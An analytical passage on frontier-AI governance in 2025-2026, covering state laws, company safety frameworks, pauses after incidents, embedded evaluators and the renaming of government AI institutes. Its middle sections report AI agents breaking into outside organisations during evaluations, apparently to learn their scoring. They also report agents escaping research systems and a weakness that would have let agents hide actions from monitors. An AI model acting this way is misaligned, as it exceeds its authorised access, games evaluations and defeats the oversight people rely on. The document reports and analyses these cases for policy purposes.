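In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, after a nearly unanimous vote. The law restored one of the lost provisions by requiring annual audits by independent third parties, the first such requirement in the country. Like the laws in California and New York, it also makes frontier developers disclose how they manage severe risks. The audits directly address decoupling because an auditor can check whether a company follows its published plan. The law does not require a company to obtain an independent evaluation before it releases a model.

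| Law | Who is covered | Harm defined | Highest fine | Start | Dropped in drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, by presumption | Serious effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Risk duties for all foundation models |
| SB 1047 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Never; vetoed | State agency; most penalties before harm |
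| SB 53 | Above 10^26; main duties above $500 million revenue | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | $1 million | January 2026 | Outside audits |
| RAISE Act | Largely as SB 53 | Largely as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | Ban on unreasonably risky releases; larger fines |

The American bills continued to define risk in catastrophic terms but lost many of the duties that might have stopped a release. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train. The limit in SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The remaining duties mostly match what the largest developers had already promised, but a company that breaks its own published framework now risks a penalty as well as embarrassment.

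### Enforcement so far

As of early October 2026, regulators do not appear to have announced a fine under any of these laws. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act before January 2027.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company treated as a high cyber risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording had been ambiguous, and that the safeguards were required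 only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act independently for long periods.

Only the attorney general can bring such a case, and no public action had followed. Still, the dispute shows that because of the law, critics can now accuse a company of acting illegally, whereas before 2026 they could accuse it only of breaking a promise. This change also gives a company's lawyers a reason to word frameworks more loosely.

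### Whether warnings of extinction serve industry

Some critics think executives talk about extinction because a distant disaster draws attention away from rules on bias, privacy and labour that would cost companies money now. If the critics are right, companies that issue the warnings should welcome laws on catastrophic risk and resist laws on present harms. Laws on present harms should also make little progress.

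The companies' positions on SB 1047 do not fit this well. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement in 2023. A year later, OpenAI and Google opposed the bill that dealt most directly with that danger, as did Meta, whose leaders had not signed. OpenAI said Congress should regulate frontier safety. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported the bill.

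Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Several industry associations opposed the bill, and OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke favourably of New York's law after Hochul weakened it. But a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president campaigned against the law's sponsor, Alex Bores, in the 2026 elections. Developers that already published frameworks gave up little by supporting these laws. The revenue threshold also exempted start-ups from the main duties, so the laws are a poor way to keep out competitors.

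Other evidence supports the critics. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the high-risk category, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter of the European code and called other parts of the rules, including those on copyright, harmful to innovation. As the critics would expect, xAI accepted duties about future disasters but rejected duties about present disputes.

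In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for the largest harms if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. The bill, which was separate from the audit law that Illinois enacted, shows how a definition of catastrophe can protect a company as well as restrain it.

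California kept passing laws on present harms while its legislators debated catastrophic risks. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, including bills on deepfakes and the labelling of AI content. Two weeks after signing SB 53, he approved the first American state law on companion chatbots. At the same time he vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots and one on automated decisions about workers. He vetoed them because he thought they were too broad, not because he thought the state should deal with extinction risk first.

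Lawmakers delayed some important rules on present harms. Colorado postponed its 2024 law against discrimination by automated systems after businesses complained about the cost. The European Union moved its main duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Supporters of these delays mostly cited competitiveness, compliance costs and unfinished technical standards, so companies could argue effectively for delay without mentioning extinction.

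*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why warnings and investment coincided: ChatGPT increased interest in AI, which led to both. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms. The strongest evidence that concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms comes from the European code, whose drafters removed discrimination from the compulsory list of risks but kept loss of control. Critics would still need to show that companies used warnings of catastrophe to get that change, since companies could instead have argued that other European laws already covered discrimination or that it was too difficult to test for in a general model.

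## Laboratory commitments under test in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the oldest of the company frameworks that lawmakers had drawn on, and dropped its best-known promise. That summer, models from several companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed some of their work.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

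Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed the company's commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready. That commitment had been in the policy since the first version, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls the old rule a "binary trigger" and the new responses more flexible. Anthropic also committed to publishing a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

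Suppose an Anthropic model crosses a threshold while its safeguards are still six months from completion, and a rival is one month behind. The old rule required Anthropic to stop, but under the new one it can continue and publish its assessment of the risk. It would have more reason to wait if the nearest rival were two years behind, but the company itself decides whether a lead is significant.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise describes risks that "depend on the actions of many developers". On this view, if the most careful developer stops, the others will still build dangerous systems, and the careful developer will lose its influence over them. The old promise was also partly a way to make staff work hard on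 safeguards, because the company would be embarrassed to fall short of its own standard. A public roadmap might have the same effect.

But a company risks embarrassment only if its standard stays fixed, and Anthropic had changed its own. Some critics of voluntary frameworks think the frameworks produce information about risks but don't stop companies from training stronger models, which is what the companies most want to do.

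The company gave up its promise as competition increased, but its leaders still believed in the danger. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks of his company's newest models, and that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". Perhaps the leaders sincerely concluded that stopping alone would make the world less safe, but they could have made the same argument in 2023, when other companies were already racing.

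California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so weakening a framework could also have weakened the developer's legal duty. Anthropic had prepared for the law with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this as one submission for the law and a different one "for real". A company with two documents can keep its ambitious promises out of the one that is legally enforceable.

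### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking part in an evaluation of their cyber skills, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

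Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Its staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office objected that the earliest case, from April, had gone undetected for roughly three months.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these break-ins to a misconfigured test environment at an outside firm, which let models reach the internet while their usual cyber safeguards were off. Misconfiguration does not explain every incident. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

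Meta disclosed a similar incident the next day. In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

These were partly ordinary security failures, since testers had disabled safeguards and left a way out. They were also small examples of what the loss-of-control narrative describes, because the models attacked targets nobody had assigned them. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 recognised in one case that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were simulated. The companies' most precise thresholds covered misuse by people, but no user had requested these attacks. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this severe.

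Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Outsiders learned of a failure in its older safeguards only because the same report disclosed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Those classifiers had been the best earlier example of a threshold changing a company's practice. They did run on other traffic, and contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but Anthropic fell short of its policy for eleven months.

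### What the companies stopped

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted some internal uses of its frontier models, mainly those in which a model could run code or use internet-connected tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes how the company then built a more restricted way to run code and reviewed individual projects before letting them continue.

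Two weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed work on Astra until safeguards were ready, as its Preparedness Framework required. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

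On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so flawed tasks can teach it to cheat. The company also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. It began releasing the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

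Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outside firms and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had announced a return to testing by the end of August, and it temporarily moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models and much of their internal use. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, but did not disclose this until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had by then barred the models from the internet.

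OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and some succeeded. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. But a separate review by METR and Redwood Research identified a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

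On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic delayed training the longest. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January 2027. He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It planned to better protect its model weights and improve its models' alignment, meaning how closely their behaviour matches what people intend.

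Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from teams such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to safety and related work, and that more than a hundred others were to follow.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated trigger | Did a written framework require it? | Length | Known cost | Did work resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
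| Late July | OpenAI halts riskier internal use of frontier models | Hugging Face attack | Unclear | Varied by project | Not published | In stages |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra | Possible Critical cyber ability | Yes | 27 days to the start of release | Not published | Yes |
| Disclosed 18 August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models for deployment | Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Partly | Two weeks | Not published | Yes |
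| Disclosed 18 August | OpenAI holds its largest planned run | The same | Partly | Until 28 August | Not published | Yes |
| August | Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and riskier training | Break-ins by its models | Unclear | Several weeks | Not published | Testing resumed |
| 31 August | Anthropic seconds staff to security | Break-ins by its models | Unclear | Not published | 150 engineers' product work | Not known |
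| 20 September | OpenAI pauses its most capable models | Unauthorised internet access | Unclear | 11 days | Not published | Yes, on 1 October |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its authority in tests | Unclear | No end date | The October launch | Not known |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic delays pretraining | Higher safety standard | No | At least six weeks | "Costly delays", no sum given | Planned for January 2027 |
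| Autumn | Anthropic moves more technical staff to safety work | Higher safety standard | No | Not published | Dozens of staff, then over 100 more | Still under way |

The Astra slowdown is the only case where a company clearly did what a published threshold required. The September pause may also have followed from the framework, since a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Anthropic's delay went beyond the requirements of its own rules, which it had loosened nine months earlier.

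No company has published what it lost by pausing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei's phrase "costly delays", which also referred to a hold on the general release of some newer models. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updates to its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, argues that everything the company needed to sell that quarter arrived on schedule. The article also cites a larger, less noticed sacrifice. Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei estimated that this probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

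### Calls to slow down

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used the phrase for the title of his 12 September essay and linked to the letter's website. The idea was therefore circulating in the industry before he adopted it, but he gave other reasons for changing his mind.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) names two developments. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, which might let capabilities outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the Hugging Face attack. It had done little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

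He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later systems. He argued that current models give researchers plenty to study, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies used the time for safety work.

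His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that companies might need limited exemptions from antitrust law to coordinate. Under one version of the plan, a company whose model reached a capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this commitment.

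In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Authorities could stop a company from training or using a model that failed safety requirements. After a large advance in capability, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor. Amodei meant the wait to prevent full recursive self-improvement by giving human researchers time to examine each model.

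Anthropic began a voluntary trial of this last rule with a 14-day wait, between 16 and 23 percent of the period Amodei wanted the law to require. During those two weeks, staff can still use the model for safety and security research. The company decides which research counts, which is hard because a technique that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz objects that this leaves unclear whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included China. He also thinks Amodei offers little argument for the claim that companies can build AI safely if they work carefully enough. If the claim is wrong, a few weeks' delay would do little good.

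### The embedded evaluators

METR's team started work at Anthropic in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions that protect information such as customer data and model architecture details.

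The arrangement gives METR more freedom than Anthropic's other evaluators have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system in which METR was the only organisation at the highest level in October. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at the lowest level, carries out narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator.

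OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring.
- Transluce will assess the company's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

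Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affected its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

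These terms are useful but narrower than Altman's pledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements as valuable work with credible partners that still falls short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that leading companies signed with President Trump in September. It did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has not given full employee-like access either, because companies have intellectual property to protect.

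Embedding evaluators addresses a weakness in outside testing. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which occurred much earlier in development. These tests also cannot show whether a company's monitoring covers all its internal uses of a model.

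Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot supply the necessary oversight. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and do not need the bank's invitation.

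The evaluators' right to publish partly addresses this objection. METR and Redwood had already reported embarrassing flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, so friendly relations with the industry do not guarantee a favourable review. However, neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a training run.

### What moved the companies

The timing suggests that incidents were the immediate cause of most of the pauses. Yet Anthropic's first break-in in April and Google's in May changed little while nobody outside the companies knew about them. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, so it seems to have been prompted by a competitor's public embarrassment rather than by its own monitoring.

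A threshold that had existed since 2023 made a difference in Astra's case. Evidence about the model's abilities triggered it, and OpenAI cited the threshold when it acted. But the Hugging Face attack may have made managers more willing to admit that they could not rule out a danger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both developments as reasons for strengthening its safeguards, so it is hard to say how quickly the company would have acted on the threshold alone.

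The risk narrative mattered mostly because it shaped how executives interpreted the incidents. Amodei saw an early version of a catastrophe and asked the industry to slow down, whereas a manager who saw only a configuration error would have corrected the configuration. But Amodei had believed in the danger for about a decade and had not supported a slowdown in 2023, so the belief alone was not enough. Outside researchers had also been asking for deeper access to models before the summer, and the incidents helped them get it. This fits Kingdon's account of a policy window.

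Political pressure did more to shape these measures than to start them. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its four evaluators, citing 80 incidents that, in the attorney general's words, showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* presents the company as having been forced to act by political pressure. The lawsuit cannot have inspired the idea, since Altman had promised evaluators two months earlier, and OpenAI probably negotiated the terms before the state filed its case. The White House Accord is a more plausible influence on the final agreements because it committed OpenAI to independent assessment.

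Commercial motives are hardest to separate from safety in Anthropic's November announcement. The company had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion. In a filing on 26 October, it had told investors that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, partly to protect its weights from theft. Protecting the weights also serves a commercial purpose, because they are the company's most valuable property. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay occurred, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the original date or the new one.

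Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The pauses and shelved release at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, may have made a delay less risky. But Anthropic was not obliged to delay, and in February it had argued against binding itself to stop while competitors continued.

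In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei says the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Extending the delay after OpenAI had returned to full speed would be a much clearer sacrifice than the first six weeks.

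## State institutes under changing political language, 2025 to December 2026

METR and Apollo Research work inside AI companies because the companies invited them. Governments can also employ their own testers, and Britain and the United States founded institutes to do this in 2023. From early 2025, officials in both countries talked less about AI safety and more about security and opportunity. In September 2026 the White House adopted the term "super intelligence". During 2025 and 2026, the British institute changed its name once and the American one twice, but their work and funding did not always change with the political language.

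### Paris and the British renaming

The summit series that began at Bletchley reached Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, contrasts the new name, AI Action Summit, with the 2023 name, AI Safety Summit. President Macron used the meeting to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. Vance objected to excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text contained too little about national security.

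On 14 February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quotes the government's explanation that the institute would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". On its website, the institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for testing models, and removed references to unequal outcomes, harm to individual welfare and public accountability.

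Loss of control remained one of the institute's concerns. On the day of the renaming, its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it still took seriously the problem of maintaining oversight of very capable systems. In a letter about the institute, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from their misuse. That July, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, which suggests that ministers did not want to drop the subject.

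Some research on society also continued. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. After the renaming, the institute still worked on all four subjects it had started with in 2023, but it no longer studied bias.

The AI Security Institute also kept publishing results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the public its first overview of two years of tests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours in a later generation of models, about a 40-fold improvement. Testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

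Transformer read the renaming mainly as an attempt to please President Trump, whose vice president had spoken in Paris that week. It also argued that grouping ethics with catastrophic risk had made measures on both harder to pass, because people who opposed one rejected the whole package. Kyle told The Times that he would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory and that he expected no objection from Trump. The government had not made them compulsory by the end of 2026.

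### The American renaming

The American institute was in a weaker position. Trump had revoked the executive order that gave it much of its work, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In March, its parent body, NIST, rewrote its agreement with outside research partners, removing mentions of AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asking partners to help reduce "ideological bias".

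AI companies wanted the government to keep testing models. In comments that month on Trump's planned AI strategy, collected in Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, Anthropic asked for a federal capacity to assess any powerful system, foreign or domestic, for national security uses and misuses. Google suggested that NIST could lead on voluntary evaluations. Both companies used language that the new administration was likely to accept, and the administration used similar language three months later.

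On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said officials had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the centre's new tasks were to help industry write voluntary standards, sign testing agreements with developers, and evaluate models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and resist what the administration considered overregulation abroad.

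The tests for misuse therefore continued under the new name. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list five areas of focus for the centre: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Loss of control is not among them, though a team working on secure deployment could still study models that evade their operators.

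### Two directors and a halt in publication

In April 2026, the government hired a new director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his resignation was confirmed on 20 July, the day before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The centre therefore had no permanent head during the most serious series of AI incidents so far.

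The US centre also stopped releasing its assessments of models. It had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April, according to NIST. By August, members of Congress were asking why such reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. NIST did later announce a paper from the centre on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation, a subject close to what went wrong in the summer. This guidance for companies does not replace public assessments of particular models.

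Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The US institute needed money. In May 2024 the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) put its annual budget at $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. The Associated Press gave the same figure in November 2026, after two changes of name, a change of president and a large increase in the models' abilities. This was about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

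On 25 June, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, that would establish the centre in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

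The bill would prevent a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre, which a name alone cannot do. It would authorise spending, but Congress would still have to approve the funds separately. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a broader draft that would give the centre a legal basis and limit state AI laws, taking away some of the powers states had just begun to use.

### An accord, a new word and a task force

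US policy had begun to change before the summer incidents. The government issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June and a national security memorandum four days later. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes them as a turn from giving companies a relatively free hand to a more cautious approach. In the order, the government asked developers to voluntarily give it early access to new models. TechTarget attributes the order largely to alarm about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws unusually fast.

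After the break-ins, a coalition of campaigners asked Senate leaders for much more in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories, who included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute, cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers as proof of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further.

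Thirteen days later, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its terms, as reported in Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to unauthorised access to technical systems. They should also employ internal monitoring teams, hire outside assessors, and create independent board committees to receive the audits and make sure managers fix the problems.

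These are safety procedures, and "alignment" is a term from the loss-of-control narrative. But the audits are voluntary, although the campaigners had asked for mandatory ones. Trump called the accord only "morally binding", and by November his administration had not said how it would check whether companies complied. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing still had if companies chose and paid their own evaluators.

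On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers had used the term for the kind of machine that Bostrom feared, but the order gave it a positive meaning. The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so the new term added no legal content. The article also notes that Trump asked his science adviser to propose a new definition.

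CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its mission barely changed. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* and *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* both describe the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" within the government.

In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* says the force has 120 days to recommend policy on cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches. Its proposals should therefore arrive in early 2027. The force has no published power over any company. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks putting an intelligence chief in charge encourages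 secrecy and sidelines privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

### What the British institute received

British ministers were using their institute's findings. In April 2026, two of them warned companies about AI-assisted hacking in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) links the warning to the institute's tests of Mythos. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026), while her American counterparts had no comparable access to the president.

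Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July. In October his chancellor, John Healey, announced a package of more than £600 million for AI as part of the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four items under the heading of security:

- £120 million extra for the AI Security Institute, for testing, research and technical standards
- £165 million for biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
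- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in defence
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in important infrastructure

These add up to £415 million, 29 percent of which goes to the institute. The rest mostly funds defence against attackers and pathogens, whatever their origin, and some of that work would be useful even if nobody worried about AI escaping control. In November the prime minister's office referred to £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. That total is about four times the institute's funding.

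Even so, £120 million is a large increase for this institute. If the American budget of $10 million is one-eighth of the British one, the British institute was spending about $80 million a year, or roughly £60 million, so the increase equals about two years of spending. Healey's announcement does not give the period the money covers, so the annual budget might double for two years or rise by much less for longer.

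The table compares the two institutes at the first change of name and in late 2026.

| | Britain, February 2025 | Britain, late 2026 | United States, June 2025 | United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Security Institute | AI Security Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
| Mission | Serious risks with security implications | Scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI | Voluntary standards, security tests, foreign models | Industry's main contact for testing and research |
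| Budget | 2024–25 level promised each year to 2030 | About $80 million a year, plus the extra £120 million | About $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Staff | Specialist team built up since 2023 | Largest government team of its kind, by its own account | Small team within NIST | Still very small, after departures |
| Head | Ian Hogarth, chair | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors | First director had left in February | Head of NIST, acting |
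| Power to demand models | None | None | None | None |
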